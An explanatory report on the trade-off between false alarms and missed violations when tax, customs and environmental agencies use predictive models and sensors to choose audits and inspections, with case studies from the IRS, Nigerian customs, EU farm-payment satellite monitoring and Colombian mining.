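A model built to minimize false alarms may choose very different people from one built to find the most unpaid tax. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95 percent chance of owing another $500, and another has a 50 percent chance of owing another $20,000. An agency that ranks people by the chance of an error audits the first and expects to recover $475. An agency that ranks them by expected amount audits the second and expects to recover $10,000, but it has a 50 percent chance of auditing someone who complied.

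Black and colleagues, from universities and the US Treasury, measured this effect with about 72,000 random IRS audits of individuals from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model selected the top 0.644 percent of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million a year, which matches the average share that the IRS audited in those years. An audit counted as no-change if it found less than $200 of unpaid tax. The older formula in the table approximates the IRS's traditional method. A random forest combines many decision trees.

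| Method | Audits without a change | Unpaid tax found | Cost of auditors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older formula, chance of an error | 12.8% | $6.1bn | $0.21bn |
| Random forest, chance of an error | 3.5% | $3.1bn | $0.08bn |
| Random forest, expected amount | 23.3% | $10.2bn | $0.50bn |
| Perfect knowledge of unpaid tax | 0% | $29.4bn | $0.33bn |

Better prediction of errors cut the number of audits that led to no change in tax by almost three quarters compared with the older formula, but it also halved the tax found. The random forest that ranked people by their chance of an error selected nobody from the highest-earning fifth of taxpayers. Yet in the random audits, misreporting became more common as income rose, and the amounts were largest in the top tenth. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on lower incomes are easier to predict. An agency that aims only to avoid false alarms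 can therefore fail to audit wealthy evaders.

Ranking by expected amount results in about 223,000 more no-change audits a year and collects $6.75 billion more after subtracting the cost of auditors' time, or roughly $30,000 for each additional false alarm. That is far more than the $3,198 that an in-person audit costs a taxpayer in the earlier estimate. If the evader's loss counts in full, however, society gains only 20 cents from each dollar recovered. With auditors' time valued as public money, the gain is then about $4,200 per additional false alarm, not far above the taxpayer's cost.

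Rules that force equal treatment across income groups did not solve the problem. When the researchers required the model to audit honest taxpayers at the same rate in every income group, and to do the same for dishonest taxpayers, the tax it found fell from $3.1 billion to about $0.5 billion. A simpler rule, that audit rates must not fall as income rises, reduced the tax found by only $50 million. Changing what the model predicts did more than either rule for both revenue and the balance between income groups.

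The researchers did not have the IRS's actual models, and random audits understate evasion by people with high incomes. Their results therefore show the effects that the choice of goal can have, not how the IRS now selects returns. The IRS's own pilot for individuals had a similar result, with the model finding more tax per audit hour but producing more no-change audits. The IRS had not decided whether to use the model when TIGTA reported in 2025.

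### Cheap audits favour cheap targets

The cost of an audit also affects who is selected. The IRS usually audits low-income people by mail and high-income people in person. In Black and colleagues' data, audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When the researchers gave each model a fixed budget of $125 million and chose the returns with the most predicted tax per dollar of audit cost, almost all the audits fell on lower-income people, even with the model that predicted amounts.

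AI could strengthen this tendency towards mail audits. Suppose a mail audit costs $100 and finds $1,500 on average, while an in-person audit costs $6,418 and finds $40,000. The mail audit finds $15 per dollar spent and the in-person audit about $6. If software halves the cost of the mail audit but cuts the cost of the in-person audit by only a tenth, those returns rise to $30 and about $7. An agency trying to raise the most revenue from a fixed budget would then shift further towards mail audits, even though taxpayers' compliance had not changed. If its budget could grow, in-person audits would still be worthwhile, since each brings in more than $30,000 after costs.

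Mail audits can also look more accurate than they are. The IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission that the return was wrong. Black and colleagues cite research finding that up to 75 percent of mail audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, ended against the taxpayer because the letter was undeliverable, nobody answered or the answer was insufficient. Some of these people probably qualified for the credit, but their cases still count as successful audits and lower the no-change rate.

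The same choices affect racial groups differently, although the IRS does not record race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They give a range because they had to infer race. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, and they trace it largely to a decision to pursue excessive credit claims ahead of other errors.

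In one analysis, if the IRS audited the same number of credit claimants but selected those with the most underreported tax of any kind, it would audit a smaller share of Black taxpayers and detect more noncompliance. More of the audits would concern business income, and fewer would concern whether a child qualifies as a dependent. Each audit would also cost more. An agency that judged its selection by cost per case or by its no-change rate would have little reason to switch.

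### What is an audit worth?

All these comparisons count only the tax that an audit finds directly. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, a working paper from the IRS and the research organization MITRE, also estimate how audits affect people who are not audited. The overall audit rate for individuals halved between 2008 and 2014, but the rate fell by almost 80 percent for people with incomes between $200,000 and $1 million and no self-employment, and rose by 12 percent for some people with small businesses. The researchers compare these changes with the misreporting that random audits found in later years, and control for other influences on compliance.

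A dollar spent on audits brings in an estimated $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from other taxpayers who report more. The return was larger in the later years, after audit rates had dropped, so deep budget cuts may do disproportionate damage. The indirect revenue is uncertain. Earlier studies put it at between 2 and 11 times the direct revenue, and two found mixed evidence of any effect. Audit rates may also have changed for reasons that themselves affected compliance.

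The value also depends on whom the IRS audits. Boning and colleagues find that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. This seems to contradict the finding that audits of low earners bring in the most revenue per dollar. The difference may partly be because Black and colleagues picked the individual tax returns with the best predicted ratio of revenue to cost and counted only auditors' time, while Boning and colleagues included more of the IRS's costs. The type of audit matters too. Beer, Erard and colleagues report in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (2025) that in-person audits generally improve later compliance, while mail audits sometimes reduce it.

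Deterrence raises *V*, the value of catching a violation, and so lowers the case threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold for an in-person audit of a suspected $20,000 violation was 41 percent. If audits bring in another $5 from other taxpayers for every $3 they find, *V* rises to about $53,000 and the threshold falls to 17 percent. If they bring in another $20, *V* is about $153,000 and the threshold is 6 percent. But if each dollar of tax is worth only 20 cents to society, these thresholds rise to 79 and 32 percent. The weight given to the taxpayer's loss therefore matters even more than the size of the deterrent effect.

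These figures depend on the assumptions that the average effect of past audits also applies to the next one, and that this effect comes from catching violators. A no-change audit of an honest taxpayer may do little to deter anyone else. Even if the lower thresholds are right, the IRS cannot simply adopt them, because its remaining examiners already have more strong cases than they can finish. For now, the estimates support hiring auditors more than they support flagging more returns.

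## What has happened in customs inspection?

Customs services also have far more cases than staff, and less time to decide than a tax authority because the goods are waiting. An importer declares a shipment's contents, origin and value, and the duty depends on all three. Customs can release the goods, ask for documents, scan the shipment or open it. Opening it can mean searching hundreds of packages in a warehouse, and the trader pays for the delay and handling even when the officers find nothing.

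### How much do customs services check?

In 2025 customs officers in the European Union (EU) made 387,588 checks on whether products met EU rules, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*. Nearly six billion items arrived, so that was 65 checks per million, down from 203 in 2022. The number of checks was stable from 2024 to 2025, but online shopping brought in far more parcels. Officers refused entry to 58,391 items, or 15 percent of those they checked. If only 1 percent of arriving items broke the rules, officers stopped about one violation in a thousand.

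A more focused search found violations much more often. Officers checked 20,000 toys and small electronic goods bought online from sellers outside the EU, and more than half broke product standards (European Commission, 2026). That rate is a poor guide to imports in general, because the officers chose products they already suspected.

Scanners can raise coverage without anyone opening a vehicle. *Border Security* (Benedict 2026), testimony to Congress from the US audit office, reports that scanning at US land crossings rose from 2 to 8 percent of cars and from 16 to 27 percent of trucks between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Officers still have to examine the images, and all four field offices that the auditors consulted sometimes had too few staff to use the scanners fully. Lithuania uses AI to help examine scans of trains. Its analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train of about 60 wagons,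 or 30 seconds a wagon. The WTO's *Smarter Screening* describes software that flags possible anomalies so that analysts can spend longer on the riskiest ones.

International law also favours selective checks. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, requires members to concentrate customs controls on high-risk consignments and speed up the release of low-risk ones. Members may also select consignments at random, and their selection criteria must not discriminate arbitrarily. The agreement sets no inspection rate and does not define high risk, so each country still chooses its own case threshold.

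### What a learned targeting model finds

*DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) presents a model built with the World Customs Organization and Nigeria's customs service. The researchers used 1.9 million Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017. Nigeria inspected nearly all imports, so the researchers knew the result for almost every declaration and largely avoided the problem of learning only from suspicious cases.

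The data for each declaration include the importer, the broker, the country, the type of goods, the quantity, the weight, the declared value and the tax due. The researchers added ratios such as value per kilogram, and marked importers, brokers, goods and origins with poor records. The model then works in three steps:

1. One hundred small decision trees sort the declaration with simple questions, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kilograms. Each tree yields one rule that the declaration fits.
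2. The model works out how much each rule matters for this importer and this type of goods.
3. It predicts the chance of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would bring in.

An officer can see which rules counted most. For one used Toyota, these included a rule for tax bills below 0.18 percent of the car's value.

The researchers trained the model on the earlier years and tested it on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24 percent were fraudulent. The counts in the table are their percentages applied to that total, rounded to the nearest ten.

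| Share of declarations inspected | Frauds found | False alarms | Share of all frauds found | Share of extra duty found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,560 | 200 | 41% | 45% |
| 2% | 4,470 | 1,060 | 72% | 67% |
| 5% | 5,360 | 8,460 | 86% | 84% |
| 10% | 5,600 | 22,050 | 90% | 89% |

When customs inspects 1 percent of shipments, 93 percent of inspections find fraud. Inspecting the most valuable shipments first would have found fraud in under 3 percent of inspections, and starting with the importers with the worst records would have found it in 11 percent. But raising the inspection rate from 5 to 10 percent finds only about 240 more frauds and adds 13,590 false alarms, nearly 60 for each additional fraud. A customs service that inspects 10 percent of shipments because it has the staff to do so may therefore be well past the point where another inspection is worth the burden on traders.

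These results may overstate how well the model works. Because of a technical fault, the records of undervalued imports contained officers' corrected values instead of the values importers first declared. The model may therefore have learned partly from information that would not exist when an officer has to choose what to inspect. The researchers ran extra experiments to check for this and expected a live trial to avoid the problem.

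The trial began at two Nigerian ports. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reports that the model detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than inspecting everything. That figure is close to the ratio of the 93 percent hit rate to the 2.24 percent base rate in the historical test, so it may come from that test rather than from the ports.

### When the fraud changes

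During the live trial, the same research group found that changes in trade could ruin the model's performance. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) simulated several years of use with declarations from three African countries that had inspected almost everything. The model began with one month of inspection results. Over the next weeks the simulated service cut its inspection rate from 100 to 10 percent, and from then on the model learned only from the shipments it had chosen.

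The researchers compared two ways of choosing shipments to inspect. In one, the model chose every shipment. In the other, it chose nine in ten and the service picked the rest at random, so random checks covered 1 percent of all imports. The table shows the extra duty found as a share of the most that any selection of that size could have found, averaged over the last 13 weeks.

| Country | Model chooses all | Model chooses 90%, random 10% |
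|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the sources of some goods changed quickly. Two countries supplied most of one category of imports in 2015, but a third dominated it from 2017. The model kept selecting shipments that resembled old frauds, so the inspections produced little data on new ones. Random inspections could not have found much unpaid duty on their own, but they provided training examples that improved the model's later selections.

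In the other two countries, the random checks did not worsen overall results because they replaced the model's weakest choices. Exploration alone worked badly. Even the best exploratory method found only 52 percent of the possible duty in country N.

Replacing the random tenth with shipments that differed from one another and about which the model was uncertain raised the result in country T from 56.7 to at most 57.7 percent. Random selection is probably still the better choice, because it also lets the service estimate how much fraud it misses. Like the tax simulation, this one leaves out deterrence, and real importers might cheat more once they saw the inspection rate fall from 100 to 10 percent.

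A country with few inspection results can also use fraud patterns learned from other countries' data. Park, Kim and Cha (2022), in *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, tested a system that lets countries share these patterns without sharing their trade records. On more than eight million declarations, it improved some countries' fraud detection by 2 to 11 times.

### New tools in 2025 and 2026

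*Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) looks for contaminated plastic scrap that traders declare as a more valuable product. It uses trade data that nobody has checked by inspection, and treats a falling unit price combined with rising volume as a warning sign. The model reaches 89 percent precision and finds 92 percent of the high-risk segments of trade. These figures measure how well it sorts trade statistics, not how often an officer would find scrap in a container. A lawful producer that cuts its prices to sell more would also show the warning sign.

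*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) is more explicit about this limit, describing its risk scores as a first filter for human reviewers, not confirmation of illegal trade.

Governments are adopting such tools anyway. iAfrica reports that Tunisia's customs service announced a machine-learning system in May 2026 that uses declared values, import histories and traders' profiles, and is meant to reduce routine inspections as well as find fraud.

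The United States is building an AI tool to detect transshipment, in which a trader sends goods through a third country to hide where they were made and avoid a tariff. In August 2026 the White House listed more than 40 countries as having a heightened risk of transshipment, according to Law360's *White House Aims Customs AI Tool At Chinese Tariff Evasion*. But many firms did move factories out of China after Donald Trump's first-term tariffs, as Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) explains. In trade data, a firm that moved its factory to Vietnam looks much like one that only changed its labels. A flag based on the route can't separate them, so a follow-up check has to establish whether the factory could have made the goods.

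### What inspectors do with a better flag

An experiment in Madagascar tested what happens after a declaration is flagged as risky. For *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (2020), Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues worked with the national customs service at eight seaports from October 2018 to February 2019. They concentrated on declarations that already had high risk scores. Each working day, a computer picked 24 of these at random, and risk analysts wrote detailed comments for the inspector on most of them. Ideally, a comment gave a realistic price, mentioned similar past shipments and told the inspector what to check. Inspectors also learned that auditors would review their handling of another random group of declarations.

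The main comparison excludes declarations on which an outside company had already given price advice. It covers 992 declarations selected for comments, 196 selected for review and 4,733 selected for neither.

| Effect of detailed comments | Change |
|---|---|
| Goods scanned | Up 10.6 percentage points |
| Fraud recorded | Up 3.1 points, from 3.2% |
| Taxes collected | Up 1% |
| Time to clear the declaration | Up 27% |

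The comments roughly doubled the fraud that inspectors recorded, but inspectors still recorded no fraud in about 94 percent of the declarations with comments. Undervaluation was common, so some of these were probably undervalued shipments that the inspector let through. Clearance also took longer for declarations in which inspectors recorded no fraud.

Only comments that gave a price or weight or referred to a past shipment increased the fraud and taxes recorded. Vaguer comments led to as many extra scans and as much delay, with no significant gain. Flagging a shipment only as risky can therefore impose the full burden on the trader and find almost nothing.

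The warning that auditors would review a case increased scanning but not recorded fraud. The researchers attribute this to weak incentives. In their survey, only 6 percent of inspectors believed that the service punished unethical behaviour.

Corruption also limited what good information could achieve. The outside company's advice was a full report on what the goods should cost. The company chose the riskiest declarations, so simply comparing declarations with and without advice would exaggerate its effect. The researchers instead compared ports and months that differed in how often the company advised on declarations with the same risk score. The advice raised recorded fraud by 21.7 percentage points and taxes by 5.2 percent. But importers had declared values about 37 percent below the company's estimates, and inspectors raised them by only about 5 percent. When an importer had declared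 half the true value, inspectors raised it by about 22 percent if the tax at stake was under $10,000 and by about 10 percent if it was more. Bribes are a likely reason, since larger tax bills give importers and inspectors more to share.

Each report cost about $250 and brought in about $441 in tax, a gain of $191. That gain excludes traders' costs, although the advice more than doubled clearance time. Even if each dollar of tax is worth a full dollar to society, delays that cost traders more than $191 per report on average would outweigh the gain. The researchers also could not measure whether inspectors used the new information to demand bribes from honest traders, though interviews suggested no widespread change.

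### Radiation alarms and where to set them

Radiation portal monitors are the simplest example of an alarm threshold at the border. Vehicles and containers pass the detectors, which sound an alarm if they detect suspicious radiation. The United States has almost 1,400 of them, and they scan nearly every container that arrives by sea. Ceramics, fertilizer and granite tiles are naturally radioactive, so ordinary cargo sets off alarms. An officer must then scan the cargo again to find the source.

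The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed new settings that better ignore harmless radiation. Alarm rates then fell by an average of 78 percent at seaports and 44 percent at land crossings, which meant more than 230,000 fewer alarms, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016).

Raising the amount of radiation needed for an alarm would, by itself, make the monitors miss some weak or shielded threats. In its announcement *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says that detection of threats improved instead. Operating records can't confirm this, because real smuggling of nuclear material is so rare that practically every alarm is false under either setting. Finding out what a monitor would miss requires tests with sample materials.

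A small drop in detection could outweigh the savings. Suppose each alarm costs $100 in officers' time and delay, and a smuggled weapon would do $100 billion of damage. Avoiding 230,000 alarms saves $23 million. If the new settings raised the chance of a weapon getting through over the same period by more than about 1 in 4,300, the change would do more harm than good. With the same figures, the case threshold for a second scan is a one-in-a-billion chance of a weapon, so a very low hit rate is acceptable here, unlike in a search for unpaid duty.

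The government has also tried to reduce errors by buying new equipment. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) describes monitors that could identify a radioactive material as well as detect it, which officials hoped would reduce both missed threats and innocent alarms. They cost much more, and Congress refused to allow full-scale purchase until the government certified a significant improvement. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) describes a plan to keep most old monitors and replace 150 to 250 at busy ports, where even the new settings left too many alarms for officers to do other work between them. GAO later found that tests of the replacements produced more nuisance alarms than planned.

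### Should customs trust some traders?

Repeated false alarms burden frequent importers most. A firm with 1,000 shipments a year and a 4 percent inspection rate faces 40 inspections annually, even if it has never broken a rule. Trusted-trader schemes offer such firms lighter checks if they pass a review. The Trade Facilitation Agreement requires its members to offer approved traders simpler procedures, and lets them consider a firm's compliance record, finances and security when approving traders. Madagascar's scheme clears approved firms' goods faster and randomly checks only a very small share of their declarations.

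The Nigerian data give some support to this approach. Fraud affected 1.6 percent of declarations from importers with more than 250 past declarations and 2.5 percent from importers new to the data. But 1.6 percent is not close to zero, and frequent importers' frauds were harder to find. When the simulated service checked the riskiest 5 percent of each group, it found 90 percent of the newcomers' frauds and 74 percent of the frequent importers'. A long trading history is therefore weak grounds for granting an exemption without a proper review.

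Critics object that violators can exploit lighter checks. A firm may join a trusted-trader programme in order to cheat or start cheating after it joins, and a smuggler may hide goods in a member's truck without the member knowing. In December 2025, the US programme alerted members to the growing use of transshipment and other ways of evading duty, according to PwC. The alert shows that officials don't treat membership as proof of compliance, though it isn't evidence that members cheat more than other importers.

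Random checks and the threat of expulsion can answer part of the objection. Suppose membership spares a firm 40 inspections a year at $1,000 each, or $200,000 over five years. Suppose also that a false declaration saves $2,000 in duty, that random checks always find the fraud, and that the firm loses its membership when caught. Cheating then loses money on average once the checks cover more than 1 percent of the firm's shipments, even without a fine. The threat of expulsion does not deter a smuggler who uses a member's truck, since the smuggler has no membership to lose.

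Better targeting weakens this deterrent. If a new model cuts inspections of honest non-members by three quarters, membership is worth only $50,000, and random checks must cover 4 percent of members' shipments to have the same effect. Customs inspected the firm at that same rate before it joined. A good risk score also partly replaces a trusted-trader scheme, because it already uses each importer's record. When the Nigerian model's later stages lacked the identities of importers and goods, the share of extra duty it found at a 1 percent inspection rate fell from 45 to 28 percent. Customs services with accurate models may therefore need these schemes less, and can reserve them for firms that agree to open their records to auditors, which gives officers evidence that declarations do not contain.

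## What has happened in environmental monitoring?

Environmental regulators oversee factories, wells, farms and mines spread across a whole country. Satellites and sensors can now monitor most of these sites for very little money, but confirming a violation often means sending someone there, which costs about as much as it ever did. Few other fields have such a wide gap between the cost of finding a suspicious case and the cost of checking it. In customs, by contrast, the goods are waiting at the port, so an officer who doubts a declaration can open the container.

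### Where to send the inspectors

Machine learning can help even without satellites, by choosing which sites to visit. Under the US Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states regulate more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than 10 percent of them in a year (Stanford News, 2018). *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Hino, Benami and Brooks, 2018) predicted how likely each facility was to fail an inspection. It found that sending the same number of inspectors to the riskiest facilities could detect over seven times as many violations. The gain fell to a doubling when every facility kept a minimum chance of inspection and the estimate allowed for differences in state budgets. The Stanford policy brief *Innovations in environmental compliance* (SIEPR) reports only the doubling, which is the more realistic figure.

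Both figures are forecasts, and the model learned from facilities that inspectors had already chosen to visit. The University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab ran a direct test with the EPA on hazardous waste. Regulators had doubted a comparison with their past hit rate, so the lab compared the model's choices with those of EPA staff. The model's choices found 82 percent more serious violators at no extra cost, and the EPA decided to expand the method nationwide. If staff choices find 10 serious violators in 100 visits, the model's choices find about 18. The number of visits that find no serious violator falls only from 90 to 82, so better targeting does much more to catch violators than to reduce visits to other facilities.

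Inspectors' own knowledge also helps a lot in deciding which plants to visit. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly, which they attribute to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, half received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. But they also find that the regulator has poor information on how much each plant pollutes, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

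The experiment is evidence against random visits as a way to reduce pollution, but a few may still be worth making to estimate what the regulator misses. Suppose a targeted visit prevents 30 tonnes of pollution and a random one prevents 10. A regulator that makes 100 of its 1,000 visits at random would then prevent about 7 percent less pollution than if it targeted them all.

### How the European Union checks farm payments

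Almost 80 percent of EU funding for agriculture and rural development goes to payments based on the area farmed (European Court of Auditors, 2020). Farmers declare each parcel of land and what they grow on it. Under the older system, national agencies made about 900,000 on-the-spot checks a year, covering about 5 percent of applicants (European Court of Auditors, *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP*, 2019). From 2018 countries could monitor every parcel by satellite instead, and since January 2023 they have had to. In Ireland that means about 1.1 million parcels, with new images every three to five days (Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine, *Area Monitoring System (AMS)*, 2021).

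Devos, Lemoine and colleagues (2018), in *Second discussion document on the introduction of monitoring to substitute OTSC*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, describe how software can judge a parcel:

1. The software plots how the satellite readings for the parcel change over the year. One type of satellite measures reflected sunlight, which indicates how much green vegetation there is. Another uses radar, which works through cloud.
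2. It looks for events in the plot, such as the appearance of bare soil or a sudden loss of vegetation after mowing.
3. It compares these events with those the declared crop should produce. Barley, for example, loses its green colour faster than wheat after its peak.
4. It applies the rules of each payment scheme. Mowing can be enough to prove that grassland is in use, while ploughing contradicts a claim for grassland that the farmer may not plough.

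The parcel then gets a colour. Green means compliant, red means non-compliant, and yellow means there is too little evidence either way. For yellow parcels, the agency can look at other records, ask the farmer for a photograph that records where it was taken, or pass the case to an expert.

Devos and colleagues advise against letting a neural network decide directly, because farmers could not follow how it reached its decisions. A farmer can understand and dispute a finding that nobody mowed a field before the deadline. The paper instead uses machine learning on earlier years' images to set the expected dates and values in the software.

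Small fields are difficult to monitor because pixels on a field's edge may mix in the neighbour's crop. The images that use sunlight have pixels 10 metres wide, so a square one-hectare field contains 100 pixels, 36 of them on the edge. A field a tenth of that size has about ten pixels, nearly all on the edge. The software can merge neighbouring parcels if the same farmer grows the same crop on them. The images are also too coarse to measure areas precisely, so the system relies on each country's register of farmland. *Technical guidance on the decision to go for substitution of OTSC* (Devos, Lemoine and colleagues, 2018) requires the register's error in total eligible area to stay below 2 percent.

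### How many red parcels are false alarms?

The Commission's researchers proposed that the software should class no more than 5 percent of correct declarations as red. They also proposed that it should eventually class no more than 5 percent of incorrect declarations as green, but considered 10 to 20 percent acceptable at first.

The paper explains the first limit as meaning that fewer than one in 20 "non-compliant farmers" should have cause to appeal. But that would limit the share of red results that are wrong, which is much stricter. In a country with a million parcels, of which 2 percent break the rules, software that wrongly classes 5 percent of the compliant parcels as red would raise 49,000 false alarms. If it catches 90 percent of the violations, it finds 18,000, so nearly three in four red parcels are false alarms. For only one in 20 red results to be wrong, the software could raise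 no more than about 950 false alarms, or about one for every thousand compliant parcels.

The paper also proposes sending people to check a small sample of fields, about 40 to 50 a week for each region up to 200 kilometres square, to measure the error rates. Over a 30-week season that gives about 1,350 fields. If 2 percent break the rules, the sample contains about 27 violations, and software with a 10 percent miss rate would miss about three. Twenty-seven violations are too few to distinguish a 10 percent miss rate from a 20 percent one. The sample gives a much more precise estimate of the false alarm rate, because it contains over 1,300 compliant fields.

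For parcels that remain yellow, the paper bases the case threshold on the money at stake for the farmer across all payments. Below €50, the agency treats them as green. Between €50 and €250, experts examine 5 percent of the parcels and the agency treats the rest as green for that year. Above €250, an expert must reach a decision. If even a field visit doesn't allow a decision, the agency pays the farmer and the parcel starts the next year as yellow.

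These limits follow the same logic as the formula for opening a case, since a check is harder to justify when little money is at stake. The paper warns agencies not to use the limits as an excuse to stop monitoring small claims.

### Letting farmers correct a claim

Under the older system, the agency inspected a sample and then penalized the farmers it caught. With satellite monitoring, it warns farmers during the season. It can remind them that it has found no sign of mowing and the deadline is near. Farmers can change the declared use of a parcel until shortly before the first payment. The 2018 rules also let them withdraw a parcel without penalty, on certain conditions, even after a red result. EuroGeographics' *Quality of Sentinel images for CAP monitoring* (2023), a set of slides, describes the aim as making red lights disappear instead of tracking them.

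Letting farmers withdraw a claim without penalty weakens deterrence, since a farmer who overclaims risks little. But high coverage can make up for that. Suppose 1,000 farmers each overclaim €200. Random inspection of 5 percent catches 50 of them, and the state overpays the other 950 by a total of €190,000. Satellites that catch 90 percent miss only 100, so the state overpays by €20,000, even if nobody pays a penalty. Overclaiming would have to increase more than ninefold before the state lost more than it did under random inspection. Random inspection could prevent the overclaims, but only with a penalty of more than 19 times the amount overclaimed.

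Irish Farmers Journal's *What is the eye in the sky doing in 2025* reports that Ireland allows payment on green and yellow parcels and sends a notice only for red ones. The farmer can accept the finding, reject it or withdraw the parcel, and may have to send photographs through an official app. In 2025 the first notices, about buildings and other artificial surfaces, gave farmers 14 days to answer.

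The procedure poses several risks for a compliant farmer. The farmer can answer each notice only once and cannot change the answer. Failing to answer can delay or reduce payment, so a farmer who misses the notice may lose money even if the flag was wrong. Even after the farmer corrects this year's claim, the department must reduce the area for previous years and apply any penalty if it finds that an ineligible feature, such as a farm road, was already there.

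Paying for yellow parcels keeps false alarms down but misses more violations. Ireland may have little choice but to accept this. It relies mainly on radar because of its cloudy weather, and its agriculture department says grazing and mowing are harder to identify by radar than ploughing and harvesting, because some vegetation always remains.

### What auditors found, and what countries measure now

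In 2019 only 15 paying agencies in five member states used the satellite data to check claims, according to the European Court of Auditors. The Court found that the Commission was still looking for ways to reduce the number of parcels that needed follow-up. Agencies were using EU-funded computing services more for tests than for routine monitoring. Progress was slower in checking environmental and climate rules than in checking basic payments. The Court's later report *Anti-fraud measures in the CAP* recommended that the Commission do more to promote new detection technology.

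EU countries must now assess the quality of their monitoring every year by checking its decisions on a representative sample of parcels against better images or, when needed, farm visits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026), which applies from January 2026, requires them to report, in hectares, the errors caused by incorrect decisions. They must also report how many parcels the monitoring found non-compliant and how many actually were non-compliant after the last date for corrections.

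Totals like these can hide both kinds of error. If the monitoring flagged 500 parcels as non-compliant and 500 really were, the totals would match. But if only 300 parcels were in both groups, the monitoring would have raised 200 false alarms and missed 200 violations. Since the countries have to examine each parcel in the sample anyway, they could publish how many errors of each kind they found with little extra work.

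The 2026 rule also limits the assessment to conditions that satellites can monitor. According to the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 21.1.2026 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2026), the main practical effect will be fewer farm visits. That reduces the burden on farmers, but the Commission will depend on each country's other controls for violations that satellites cannot detect.

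### Telling officials where the illegal mines are

Saavedra (2022), in *Technology and State Capacity*, tested what officials do with satellite detections in Colombia, where 82 percent of the mined area has no legal title. Saavedra used a machine-learning model to find likely mines in satellite images and randomly divided 842 municipalities into four groups. In the first group the mayor received a letter listing five likely mines, in the second the air force received it on behalf of the national government, in the third both did, and in the fourth nobody did. Saavedra sent letters in 2017, 2019 and 2021, and asked the recipients to confirm whether each location was a mine.

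In tests on 2010 images, 79 percent of the pixels that the model labelled as mines were mines. Of the locations sent by letter in 2017 to municipalities that replied, about 50 percent were mines. The model was using newer images by then, and the letters gave every municipality equal weight, although mining is concentrated in a few.

Local officials' replies were correct 98 percent of the time when a location was not a mine, but only 27 percent of the time when it was. Judging the model by these replies would have put its hit rate at about 14 percent instead of 50. Local officials were also about 15 percentage points less accurate about illegal mines than about legal ones. Saavedra did not find this difference in the national government's replies once he compared locations within the same municipality. The age of the mine and its distance from the town hall did not explain the gap among local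 officials, and Saavedra suspects that some of them colluded with miners.

Checking the locations also took a lot of work. About half of the local authorities replied in 2017, a quarter in 2019 and 40 percent in 2021. Some had no resources for the checks, and a few could not visit because of armed groups. The national government checked its locations in 2017 but not in later rounds, when it faced 2,000 checks and the official responsible had left.

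The letters nevertheless reduced illegal mining. Saavedra measured it with expert-validated United Nations maps, which cover only gold mining. The table shows the change in the illegal share of mined area, in percentage points.

| Who received the letter | Locations in the letter | Neighbouring squares, about 1 km away | Elsewhere in the municipality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor only | −10.1 | −11.8 | +6.2 |
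| National government only | −15.4 | −15.7 | +2.7 |
| Both | −8.1 | −11.7 | +5.3 |

Illegal mining fell by 11 percent in and around the listed locations but increased elsewhere, so the net reduction was 7 percent. An agency that checked only the places it had flagged would have overestimated its success by more than half. The differences between the three groups could be due to chance.

In Colombia, letters in which all five locations were wrong seem to have worked about as well as accurate ones, though the estimate is imprecise. In the World Bank's *Failing and succeeding at reducing illegal extraction with information*, the economist Gabriel Englander concludes that officials reacted mainly to the threat that monitoring could expose their inaction. Englander's own studies repeatedly found that better data on illegal fishing had no effect. For information to help, officials have to receive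 it, be able to act on it and change what they do. A patrol crew without fuel for its boat can't act on a better map. If the Colombian letters worked mainly through the threat of exposure, that threat may fade once officials learn that nobody follows up.

### Methane alerts

A small number of large leaks from oil and gas sites cause a disproportionate share of the industry's emissions of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. The European satellite Sentinel-5P covers the whole globe daily but generally detects only methane plumes of several tonnes an hour or more. Satellites aimed at single sites can detect leaks as small as about 100 kilograms an hour in good conditions, but they cover few places at a time.

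The US "super-emitter" programme, which the EPA created in 2024, uses 100 kilograms an hour as its cut-off. Approved third parties report large leaks to the EPA, which passes credible reports to the operator, who must then investigate. A site that releases 100 kilograms an hour for one day can trigger an alert with 2.4 tonnes of emissions, while a site that leaks 50 kilograms an hour all year emits 438 tonnes and never reaches the cut-off.

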